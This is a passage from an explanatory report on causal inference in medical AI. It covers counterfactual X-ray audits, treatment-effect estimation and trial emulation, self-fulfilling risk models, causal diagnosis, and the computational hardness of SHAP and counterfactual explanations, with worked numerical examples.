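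The other image models offer weaker guarantees. Rasal and colleagues acknowledge that their semantic model is not identifiable. Xing and colleagues' RadCF works on compressed scans, which allows higher resolution but loses the guarantee for full images. Vishnubhatla and colleagues add that running a ready-made generator backwards is not by itself abduction. It finds numbers that reproduce the scan, but they may not be the patient's personal term in any causal model.

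### Wrong arrows and missing confounders

The accuracy of even an identifiable counterfactual depends on its causal graph. Pawlowski and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. They used three models to thicken the strokes and compared the results with the true counterfactuals, which they could compute.

| Graph | Average pixel error |
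|---|---|
| Correct graph | 17.6 |
| No arrow from thickness to brightness | 31.8 |
| No arrows at all | 41.6 |

The model without the arrow from thickness to brightness made the digits thicker but no brighter. This flaw could not be detected from the reconstruction error, because the model reproduced the original digits slightly more accurately than the model with the correct graph (an average error of 4.26 against 4.43). It could be detected from the model's worse fit to the brightness values. The log-likelihood of brightness given thickness was −5.19, against −4.30 with the correct graph (higher is better).

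A missing confounder can distort the answer even when every arrow in the graph is correct. Suppose researchers estimated the ventricle equation from people scanned in the same year. The 70-year-olds were born 20 years before the 50-year-olds, and differences in childhood nutrition may have affected their brains. Year of birth is then a common cause of age at the scan and ventricle volume. If ageing itself adds only 0.3 ml a year and the rest of the 0.5 ml comes from year of birth, the patient would have had 36 − 20 × 0.3 = 30 ml at age 50, rather than the 26 ml the model gives.

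If a causal graph leaves out a confounder, the image generator can add or remove objects by mistake. Very ill patients, for example, are more likely to be X-rayed lying down and to have tubes in the chest. If the graph omits both the severity of the illness and the tubes, the generator may associate tubes with that view and add one when an investigator changes only the view. In a Brazilian collection where medical devices were correlated with view and disease, Xing and colleagues added devices to the graph so that they could edit the devices separately. These edits succeeded in 73% of cases.

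Adding a variable helps only if someone has recorded it. Xing and colleagues accept that real hospital data probably contain hidden confounders and that observational data alone cannot rule them out.

### Testing a classifier on altered patients

Developers can use counterfactual images as training data, to make scans from different hospitals more alike, or to audit a finished classifier. An audit needs fewer causal assumptions than a claim about the patient, because a changed answer shows that some difference between the images affected the classifier, even if the graph is wrong. Developers have to rely on the graph and the generator when they attribute the change to a particular characteristic, since the generator may also have changed something else, for example by adding a ruler next to a melanoma.

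Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect effusion, each on a dataset in which the X-ray view predicted effusion more strongly than in the one before. They then changed only the view in test X-rays. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% for the classifier trained without the view as a shortcut to 47% for the one trained with the strongest shortcut. On real images, all ten had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have reliably revealed the shortcut.

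The steady rise across the ten classifiers is more informative than any single percentage. In Xing and colleagues' main tests, after RadCF changed an X-ray's view, an independent predictor gave a different effusion status from the original in 27% of cases. Some of the edits may therefore have altered the visible fluid, and even a sound classifier should then change its prediction. This flaw would affect all ten classifiers, so it cannot easily explain the rise.

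In September 2026, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, turned this kind of audit into a set of general measures. They generate M versions of each patient's X-ray with different values of a characteristic that should not matter, and average the classifier's predictions:

p̄ = (1/M) Σ_m g(x̃_m)

Here x̃_m is one altered X-ray and g is the predicted probability of disease. Suppose a classifier gives a patient a probability of 0.64, and the clinic flags everyone above 0.5. Four altered versions of the X-ray get 0.66, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.30. Their average is 0.48, so the patient would not be flagged based on the average. The flip rate for this patient is 50%, because two of the four versions fall below the threshold. Ibrahim and colleagues also measure how much the predictions vary and how large the error is for the worst version.

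The causal graph includes age, sex, race, lung size and effusion as causes of the image. The researchers varied age and sex, using eight ages from 20 to 90 for each sex, which gave 16 versions per patient. To test whether the measures detect bias, they built classifiers that were increasingly biased. In some, they added a fixed amount to every female patient's score. They trained others on data from which they had removed many men with effusions and many healthy women, or on data that linked old age to effusion.

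Averaged over three runs, the standard test error rose in about 6.3 of the nine steps from a less biased classifier to a more biased one, while the counterfactual errors rose in 7.3 to 8.7. The improvement is moderate, and three of the nine steps were easy to detect because the developers had added the bias directly to the score according to the patient's sex.

The counterfactual measures are also hard to interpret for a single classifier. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested classifiers on X-rays from a second collection, 14.3% of predictions flipped for the classifier with no added bias, compared with 15.8% for the one with the strongest sex bias in its training data. The 14.3% could come from a real sensitivity to age and sex or from flaws in the generated images. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the measures alongside checks of the generator and ordinary tests on outside data.

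Calculating the flip rate does not require a diagnosis for each test image. Developers usually look for bias by comparing a classifier's accuracy between groups, which requires correct labels. Across 21 trained classifiers, the measures of stability correlated strongly with these differences in accuracy. A hospital could therefore use these measures to look for signs of bias before it has confirmed diagnoses, although most of the classifiers tested had deliberately strong biases.

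Ibrahim and colleagues did not vary race, and a test that did would be harder to interpret. Networks can predict a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray with an AUC of 0.95, but the label may be associated with many features of the image, including some that differ between hospitals. A generator that changes "race" may change any of these. Xing and colleagues describe their changes to age and sex as questions about how an X-ray would look, since a doctor cannot change either one.

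The same method could test whether a classifier is sensitive to the scanner, if the graph included the scanner and the training data recorded it. None of these studies ran that test. The closest is the 2023 brain model, which could switch a scan between two types of MRI sequence. The predictor recognised the requested sequence perfectly, but this shows only that the images had the right general appearance. Researchers could check the details by scanning the same person with both sequences and comparing the generated image with the real one.

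## Predicting what a different treatment would do

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how the patient would fare with and without it. An explanation of a risk score can't provide this information, so some researchers estimate treatment effects directly, from randomised trials or ordinary medical records.

### Two potential outcomes for each patient

Many of them use a notation developed by the statistician Donald Rubin. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. If T records whether a patient gets the treatment, Y(1) is the outcome under do(T = 1). According to *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), potential outcomes and structural causal models can express the same things.

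The treatment effect for one patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers estimate averages instead, either over everyone or over patients who share the recorded characteristics x:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Medical papers often call τ(x) an "individualised treatment effect", but it is an average. Suppose 20 in 100 patients with a certain profile die without a drug and 15 in 100 die with it, so τ(x) is −5 percentage points. The drug may save five patients and harm nobody, or it may save 15 and kill 10 others. As with the asthma patients, even a perfect trial could not distinguish these possibilities.

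### What the records have to satisfy

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to treatment at random, so the difference in average outcomes between the groups estimates the treatment's average effect. In ordinary medical records, doctors chose the treatment, so an analyst needs further assumptions to estimate that effect.

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under either option. A surgeon may decide not to operate because a patient looks frail. If the record doesn't mention frailty, the patients who had surgery will do better partly because they were stronger, and the operation will look more effective than it is.

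Overlap means that every type of patient in the analysis has some chance of getting each treatment:

0 < P(T = 1 | X = x) < 1

If doctors never give a drug to patients with severe kidney disease, the records contain no information about how such patients respond to it. A model can still predict their response, but only by extrapolating from people with healthier kidneys.

Consistency means that a treated patient's actual outcome equals Y(1), which requires a clear definition of the treatment. An entry for "aspirin" could mean a single tablet or a month of daily doses. If an analysis combines the two, it estimates the effect of a mixture that no doctor would prescribe. Analysts usually also assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another patient's outcome, which is false for vaccines against infectious diseases.

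Analysts can check overlap by counting patients, but the records can't rule out an unrecorded confounder.

### A drug that looks harmful

In this invented example, doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild illness | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
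| All patients | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The drug appears to raise the risk of death by 9 points, although it lowers the risk in both groups, because severity is a confounder. If there are no others, the adjustment formula gives the average effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σ_z [P(death | T = 1, z) − P(death | T = 0, z)] P(z)

Half of the patients are severely ill, so the result is 0.5 × (30 − 40) + 0.5 × (5 − 10) = −7.5 percentage points. The drug prevents 75 deaths per thousand patients.

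With dozens of characteristics, most groups would contain too few patients to compare, so analysts often use the propensity score, which is the probability that a patient with characteristics x gets the treatment. They can match treated and untreated patients with similar scores, or weight each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. In the example, severely ill patients have an 80% chance of getting the drug and mildly ill patients have a 20% chance, so those who get it have weights of 1.25 and 5, respectively. Weighted deaths with the drug are then 120 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 175 per thousand, which matches the 17.5% from the formula.

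The weights also show why overlap matters. If only one severely ill patient in 500 went without the drug, that patient would get a weight of 500, and that patient's death could decide the result.

### Emulating a trial

Adjustment can't repair a badly designed comparison. Suppose 1,000 patients are diagnosed with a disease, and a useless drug becomes available a month later. By then 100 have died. Half of the 900 survivors take the drug, and 45 people in each half die later. An analyst who compares all takers with all non-takers finds death rates of 45 in 450 (10%) and 145 in 550 (26%). The drug looks effective only because people had to survive the first month to get it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

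Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such errors. The researcher describes the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitates it with records:

1. Specify who would be eligible, which treatments the trial would compare, what outcome it would measure, and for how long.
2. Find patients in the records who met the criteria, and start follow-up for everyone at the point where a trial would have assigned treatment.
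3. Adjust for recorded differences between the groups.
4. Compare the outcomes as the trial would have done.

In the example, follow-up would start after a month for both groups, and each would have a death rate of 10%.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested the approach on trials with known results. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the project used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. The team matched patients on propensity scores built from more than 100 characteristics and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes. The table shows four of the results as hazard ratios, where a value below 1 means fewer bad outcomes with the drug under study.

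| Trial | Records, unadjusted | Records, adjusted | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| PARADIGM-HF (heart failure) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

The osteoporosis drug looked slightly harmful before adjustment and clearly helpful after it, the same pattern as in the invented example. The approach failed badly in the lung disease comparison. The treatment appeared harmful in the records even after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.23, but it helped patients in the trial.

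Across all 32 trials, the emulated and randomised estimates had a correlation of 0.82, and the emulated estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval for 66% of trials. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, although the team chose this division after seeing the results. The team had also selected trials that seemed suitable for emulation, so these figures apply to favourable conditions.

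Two of the 32 trials were still running when the team completed its emulations, so nobody could have adjusted the analysis to fit the trial results. The emulations gave 0.91 and 1.35, and the trials later gave 0.98 and 1.28. The second match is weak evidence because that trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79.

A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), found weaker agreement. It covered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. The errors nearly cancelled out across pairs, but in about four in ten pairs the emulated estimate differed from the trial's by 20% or more.

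Some of the mismatches have identifiable sources. Emulations did worse when the treatment took time to work, possibly because patients in ordinary care stop taking drugs sooner than trial participants do. Two emulations that didn't match their trials' results used records in which 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial. A separate analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE also found larger discrepancies for treatments that began in hospital, which insurance claims don't record, and for trials that required patients to stop their existing medication.

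Every emulation in the review came after the trial it imitated, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, so researchers could have known which answer to expect. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of observational studies that were published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, but they were not necessarily designed as emulations, so worse design could also explain their errors.

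### Estimating effects for different kinds of patient

An average effect can hide differences between patients that matter for treatment. Several methods estimate τ(x), and many of them, called meta-learners, adapt ordinary prediction models.

An S-learner trains a single model μ with the treatment as one of its inputs, then changes that input:

τ(x) = μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)

A T-learner trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, and subtracts their predictions:

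τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

The S-learner does the same calculation as changing "medication" to "no medication" in the New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk, where the result was misleading. The calculation gives a treatment effect only if the assumptions about confounding, overlap and consistency hold.

An X-learner also starts with two outcome models, but uses them to estimate the outcome each patient would have had under the other treatment option. In the invented example, severely ill patients have a risk of 0.4 without the drug. A treated patient who died gets an estimated effect of 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and one who survived gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Since 30% of these treated patients died, the values average 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.1, the correct effect. The method does the same for untreated patients, then trains further models to predict these values from the patients' characteristics. A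 DR-learner (short for doubly robust) combines outcome predictions with propensity scores, so in large samples, an error in one of the two doesn't necessarily bias the result.

A causal forest averages many decision trees. Ordinary trees group patients by risk, but these trees are built to find groups in which the treatment has different effects. *The High-benefit Approach* gives an example in which a treatment reduces adverse events by 3 points in women over 65 but may increase them by 2 points in men with a systolic blood pressure below 140. The usual method chooses the splits using one part of the data and estimates the effects using another, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance differences for real ones.

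### Testing individual predictions

Researchers can check predicted treatment effects in groups of patients, but not in a single patient. If patients with a large predicted benefit do benefit more, the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated patients should be larger among them than among other patients.

*Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on 17 methods, using two randomised trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. Randomisation removed confounding, so the methods had much better data than hospital records would provide. Chen and colleagues trained each method on two thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

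The table shows results from the first trial, with death or dependency at six months as the outcome. The c-for-benefit measures how well a method ranks patients by how much they benefit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration score is 1 if the predicted effects match the observed effects in each group, and negative if the predictions are worse than assuming everyone has the average effect. BART is a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

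| Method | c-for-benefit, training patients | c-for-benefit, new patients | Calibration, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | −1.70 |
| T-learner, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | −5.86 |
| X-learner, BART | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.43 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | −0.01 |

No method ranked new patients much better than chance, and 14 of the 16 methods with a calibration score were less well calibrated than the plain average. The X-learner with BART was the main exception on calibration, but it ranked patients barely better than the others did. The methods failed in similar ways when trained on one trial and tested on the other.

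The methods may have failed partly because aspirin helps nearly all patients by a similar amount. In these trials, it left about 13 fewer patients per thousand dead or dependent. But the methods predicted that its effect would vary substantially and that it would harm some patients. A doctor who withheld aspirin from those patients could have caused avoidable deaths.

Chen and colleagues also simulated patients whose treatment effects did vary. Logistic regression with the correct form recovered the effects, while the causal forest and the random forest T-learner performed poorly, so the study doesn't show that individual effects are impossible to estimate. Several methods in the study predicted outcomes accurately and predicted effects that varied widely between patients, but still got the individual effects wrong. This undermines the common use of either property as a reason to trust an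 estimate.

Other recent evaluations were more favourable, but most tested less. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (2026) describes a model fitted to observational data on thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot. The model predicted that thrombectomy would raise the share of patients with a good outcome in the randomised trial MR CLEAN by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The increase measured in the trial was 13.5 points, with an interval from 5.1 to 21.9. This supports the predicted average effect, but a model could get the average right and still be wrong about which patients benefit.

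*Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a kidney disease, reports a check closer to the one Chen and colleagues used. The researchers divided a validation cohort of 558 patients into three equal groups by predicted benefit, and the estimated benefit was greatest in the group with the highest predictions. This suggests that the ranking is informative, but a comparison of three groups cannot confirm the benefit predicted for each patient.

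A further test is whether the predictions lead to better treatment decisions. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Treatment Personalization in Clinical Trials* (2026) applies this test to UNIFI, a trial of maintenance therapy for ulcerative colitis. Features seen during endoscopy were strongly associated with the size of the treatment effect. But when the researchers let the model use these features to assign treatment, its estimated results got worse in patients held out from training. The features mainly indicated how severe the disease was and did not reliably identify who would benefit. Reading a SHAP ranking as treatment advice similarly confuses risk with benefit.

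### Treatment as a series of decisions

Doctors often adjust treatment as the patient's condition changes, which makes confounding harder to remove. Suppose a doctor decides on day 1, and again on day 2, whether to give a patient a drug. The day-1 dose affects how ill the patient is on day 2, which affects both the second decision and the risk of death. Illness on day 2 therefore mediates the first dose's effect on death and confounds the estimated effect of the second dose.

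In an invented case, 60% of patients are severely ill on day 2 without the first dose and 20% with it. If nobody gets a second dose, 30% of the severely ill and 5% of the others die. The first dose then lowers mortality from 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. An analyst who adjusts for illness on day 2 by comparing severely ill patients with each other, and the others with each other, would find no effect, because the first dose lowers mortality only by preventing severe illness.

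The g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986, solves this by letting the illness respond to the first dose. For doses a₁ and a₂ and illness l on day 2, it is

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_l P(y | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁)

The g-formula weights the groups by P(l | a₁), their expected share after the chosen first dose, whereas the ordinary adjustment formula would use P(l), their share of the whole population. The g-formula still requires the records to contain every confounder of each decision, and the version above assumes that nothing confounds the first decision.

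Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a set of rules that selects a treatment at each step to maximise a long-term reward such as survival. Developers usually can't let the software experiment on patients, so it has to learn from doctors' recorded decisions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains that many standard methods assume that a limited set of recorded variables captures everything relevant about the past. If doctors also acted on something unrecorded, the learned policy may be biased.

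VentPilot, a system published in October 2026, recommends settings for mechanical ventilators. Its developers used records of 4,296 adults from hospitals in South Korea and the United States. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that, in a group of 283 patients, those whose care more closely resembled the recommendations had 5.0 more days free of the ventilator. In an outside group of 1,011, the difference was 3.1 days. The analysis weighted patients to make them more comparable, but nobody had assigned their care to follow VentPilot. Patients who were already recovering may have been easier to keep within the recommended settings.

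The developers also estimated from the records that VentPilot's policy would have performed better than the doctors' actual decisions. This estimate has the same weakness because it depends on the same records. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign some patients or hospital units to VentPilot at random.

More ambitious proposals involve a "digital twin", a computer model of a particular patient on which doctors could test treatments. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, propose building such twins from networks that represent causal relationships among genes, organs and symptoms. They call this an aspiration and warn of "causal-washing", the use of causal vocabulary without rigorous evidence. Many biological networks that researchers use as causal graphs mix direct effects with indirect associations, so their supposed causal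 links need experimental support.

### How an accurate prediction can cause harm

Hospitals often use ordinary risk models to guide treatment without estimating what the treatment does. In the asthma case, a correct forecast could have led a hospital to withdraw the care that made the forecast correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a forecast can appear even more accurate after its use has harmed patients.

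Their main example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients unnecessary side effects, so it treats only those likely to live for at least six months. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped.

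Invented numbers show how this affects the model's apparent performance. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours, and before the change everyone gets radiotherapy.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before the change | Survival after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60%, still treated |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20%, no longer treated |

The policy halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

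A model predicts outcomes under the old treatment policy. Using it changes the treatment of one group, and whether that group does better or worse depends on the treatment's effect, which the model never estimated. If patients with a poor prognosis lose a treatment that helps them, their outcomes get worse in the direction the model predicted, which makes its ranking more accurate.

The opposite can happen to a useful model. If a hospital starts treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, fewer of them have the predicted outcome and the AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody:

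| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients with a poor prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients with a poor prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

The last row shows the radiotherapy example. The table omits the model's accuracy on past data because that accuracy does not affect the result. Even successful validation at another hospital would not show that using the model helps patients.

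A second theorem concerns calibration, which means that predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal a problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But staff might blame outdated data and retrain the model. The new version would correctly predict 20%, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment.

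Van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases at ordinary effect sizes in their numerical experiments, including some in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They did not measure how often this happens in hospitals, where policies are rarely as simple as treating everyone or nobody. But doctors do reason as in the example, using prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

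They recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and compares the outcomes of all their patients with those of the other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is weaker, because other aspects of care may change at the same time. They also recommend that developers who want to improve treatment decisions predict the outcome under each treatment option, or estimate τ(x), instead of predicting risk under whatever care patients happened to receive.

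### Diagnosis as a causal question

Diagnosis can also involve a counterfactual question, since doctors want to know which disease is causing the patient's symptoms. Most diagnostic software instead ranks diseases by P(D | E), the probability of disease D given the evidence E. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) gives the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among elderly smokers, so the patient may well have it, but angina explains the symptoms better.

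They propose two measures of how far a disease is responsible. Expected disablement is the number of symptoms that would disappear, on average, if doctors cured only that disease. Expected sufficiency is the number that would remain if every other possible cause were absent. For a single symptom S, expected disablement reduces to

P(S absent under do(D = absent) | S present, other evidence)

Suppose 60% of patients like this one have emphysema and, independently, 10% have angina. In this simplified example, emphysema never causes chest pain, angina causes it in 80% of those who have it, and other causes produce it in 10% of everyone. The overall chance of chest pain is 17.2%. For a patient who has it, the probabilities and measures are:

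| | Emphysema | Angina |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of having the disease | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Expected disablement | 0 | 0.42 |
| Expected sufficiency | 0 | 0.47 |

Emphysema ranks first by probability, but both causal measures rule it out. Angina's expected disablement is slightly lower than its expected sufficiency because some patients have a second cause of pain, so curing their angina would not relieve it.

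To calculate these values, Richens and colleagues need to know how diseases combine to cause symptoms. They assume a "noisy-OR" model, in which each disease independently either triggers a symptom or fails to, and a single trigger is enough. The model excludes diseases that suppress a symptom and diseases that produce one only in combination with others. As with the counterfactual images, data alone could not confirm these values.

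They tested the idea on 1,671 written cases, using the same disease network for both ranking methods. Forty-four doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases, and an answer was correct if the true disease was anywhere on the doctor's list. The software's lists were the same length as the doctors'. The doctors averaged 71.4% accuracy, the ranking by probability 72.5%, and the counterfactual ranking 77.3%, which placed it in the top quarter of the doctors. The counterfactual method ranked the true disease higher than the probability method did in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%.

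The gain was smaller for the first disease on the list, at about 2.5 points. It was larger for rare diseases and for diseases further down the list, where the counterfactual ranking cut errors by about 30%. A better list of alternatives helps a doctor decide which tests to order.

Because only the ranking rule differed, the experiment supports the causal measures more directly than a comparison of two unrelated systems would. But the cases were written descriptions of typical patients, which are tidier than real consultations. Doctors and epidemiologists had also supplied the network's causal relationships, so the software did not have to discover them. The two counterfactual measures gave almost identical results, and Richens and colleagues compared them with only one other ranking. A simpler rule, such as excluding diseases that cannot cause any of the symptoms, might have produced part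 of the improvement.

The study came from Babylon Health, a digital health company, and University College London. In 2021 the journal published an *Author Correction* to the competing interests, data availability and code availability statements, and to a table of results. Richens and colleagues suggested testing the software as a second opinion for doctors, since it did better than doctors on the harder cases.

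Language models learn from text and have no explicit disease network in which someone could switch off angina and recalculate the symptoms. *Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review, describes their ability to reason causally as debated. It cites evidence that GPT-4 could work out which of two variables caused the other well enough to diagnose nerve pain accurately. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much more capable, so its limitations are a poor guide to theirs.

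A correct diagnosis does not show how a language model reached it. Medical textbooks state that angina causes chest pain, so a model may be able to choose angina over emphysema using only causal knowledge that other people established. A correct diagnosis is less reliable evidence that the model can work out what would change if the case were different, because accuracy was a poor guide to that ability in the audit of licensing exam questions.

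## What these explanations cost to compute

Some explanations of a medical AI prediction take half a second to compute, while others would take years. Complexity theory describes how quickly the work can grow as models and patient records get larger. Measurements show how much time and memory a particular program needed on a particular machine. Some methods also need extensive preparation, such as training an image generator or building a causal graph, but a hospital can reuse the result for many patients.

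### How often the model has to run

Rerunning the model takes much of the computing time in methods that change its input, so the number of runs gives a rough estimate of the computation needed.

| Method | What it tries | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | 11 anatomical regions and 4 pairs | 15 |
| Occlusion on a 16 × 16 grid | Each patch | 256 |
| Occlusion of anatomical regions | Every combination of 11 regions | 2,048 |
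| Occlusion on a 16 × 16 grid | Each pair of patches | 32,640 |
| Exact Shapley values | Every subset of 30 features | 1,073,741,824 |

The Shapley formula covers every subset of the features, so each extra feature doubles the work. Three features have 8 subsets and 30 have about 1.07 billion. At 1,000 predictions a second, a computer would need 12 days to explain one patient's risk score based on 30 features, even if the values for the unknown features came from a single reference patient. With 100 reference patients, it would need more than three years.

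Testing named regions takes little compute because there are few of them. With 2,048 runs, a developer could hide every combination of MedFocus's 11 regions and find the interactions that MedFocus misses. Doing the same for 256 patches would take about 10^77 runs.

Kelly and colleagues give a formula for ReX, which searches for the smallest part of an image that is enough for the classification. The number of model runs is at most proportional to

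2^s × n × N

where s is the number of parts in each division, n the number of pixels and N the number of random divisions from which the search starts. By default s is 4, so each division has 16 combinations to test. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and 20 starting divisions, the formula gives about 16 million. A real search can need far fewer runs because ReX stops dividing parts that have no influence. If only one part survived each round, ReX would reach single pixels after eight rounds, and the 20 searches would take 8 × 16 × 20 = 2,560 runs. Kelly and colleagues do not report running times.

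### What makes a problem hard

In complexity theory, a problem counts as easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. An algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of features takes four times as long on 60 features as on 30, while one whose running time doubles with each added feature takes about a billion times as long.

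NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can quickly check a "yes" answer, given evidence for it. One such problem is whether changing at most three entries in a patient's record would flip the prediction. Checking three proposed changes takes one run of the model, but finding them may take a long search. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

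The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the sets of three changes that would flip the prediction. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Computing Shapley values is often #P-hard because they average over so many subsets of features.

A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it has no fast algorithm unless P = NP. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it.

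*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) classifies how hard it is to compute exact SHAP values for different models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) does the same for finding the closest counterfactual.

| Model | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Closest counterfactual |
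|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Single decision tree | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Tree ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that takes a majority vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The conditional column assumes correlated features. With independent features, the first three rows would be easy in this column too. Most of the counterfactual results assume yes-or-no features.

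The difficulty of computing Shapley values for a tree ensemble can depend on how the model combines its trees. If the model adds up the trees' outputs, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values in the separate trees, so the software can handle one tree at a time. This does not work for a majority vote, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that case is hard by building an ensemble that encodes a logic puzzle with m conditions. Each of m trees votes "yes" if its condition holds, and m − 1 further trees always vote "no", so "yes" wins only if every condition holds. An extra feature switches the first m trees on. Each subset of the other features is then one attempt at the puzzle, and the extra feature's Shapley value is above zero only if some attempt succeeds. A fast way to compute that value would therefore solve the puzzle, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

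For neural networks, the proof uses a voting committee. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 52. The member with one vote matters only if some group of the others has exactly 51 votes, and no group does. With many members, finding out whether such a group exists is a hard problem. A neural network can reproduce the committee's decisions, so calculating its exact Shapley values would show whether such a group exists.

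### Why conditional values are harder

The software can compute marginal values by calculating Shapley values against one reference patient at a time and averaging the results. For conditional values, it must find the patients who share the known features, and that group changes with every subset of known features. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that computing conditional values is #P-hard even when the data are just a table of recorded cases.

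A 2020 paper presented a version of TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for decision trees, as a fast way to compute conditional values, but online discussions pointed out an error. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that no correction could make the algorithm both fast and exact for every tree, unless P = NP. According to Marzouk and colleagues, TreeSHAP typically computes marginal values.

Suppose a disease makes several symptoms more likely, and the symptoms are otherwise unrelated. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional values are hard to compute even with this very simple form of dependence and a trivial classifier. Marginal values remain easy to compute for the models in the first three rows of the table, including under a broad family of distributions with correlated features.

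When features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average prediction, which is #P-hard for logistic regression, one of the most common clinical models. The difficulty comes from the last step, which converts a weighted sum, the log-odds, into a probability. If the software explains the log-odds instead, the model is linear and exact marginal SHAP values are easy to compute. These values are harder to interpret, because adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 10% risk to 23% but a 50% risk to 73%.

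### How hard it is to find the closest counterfactual

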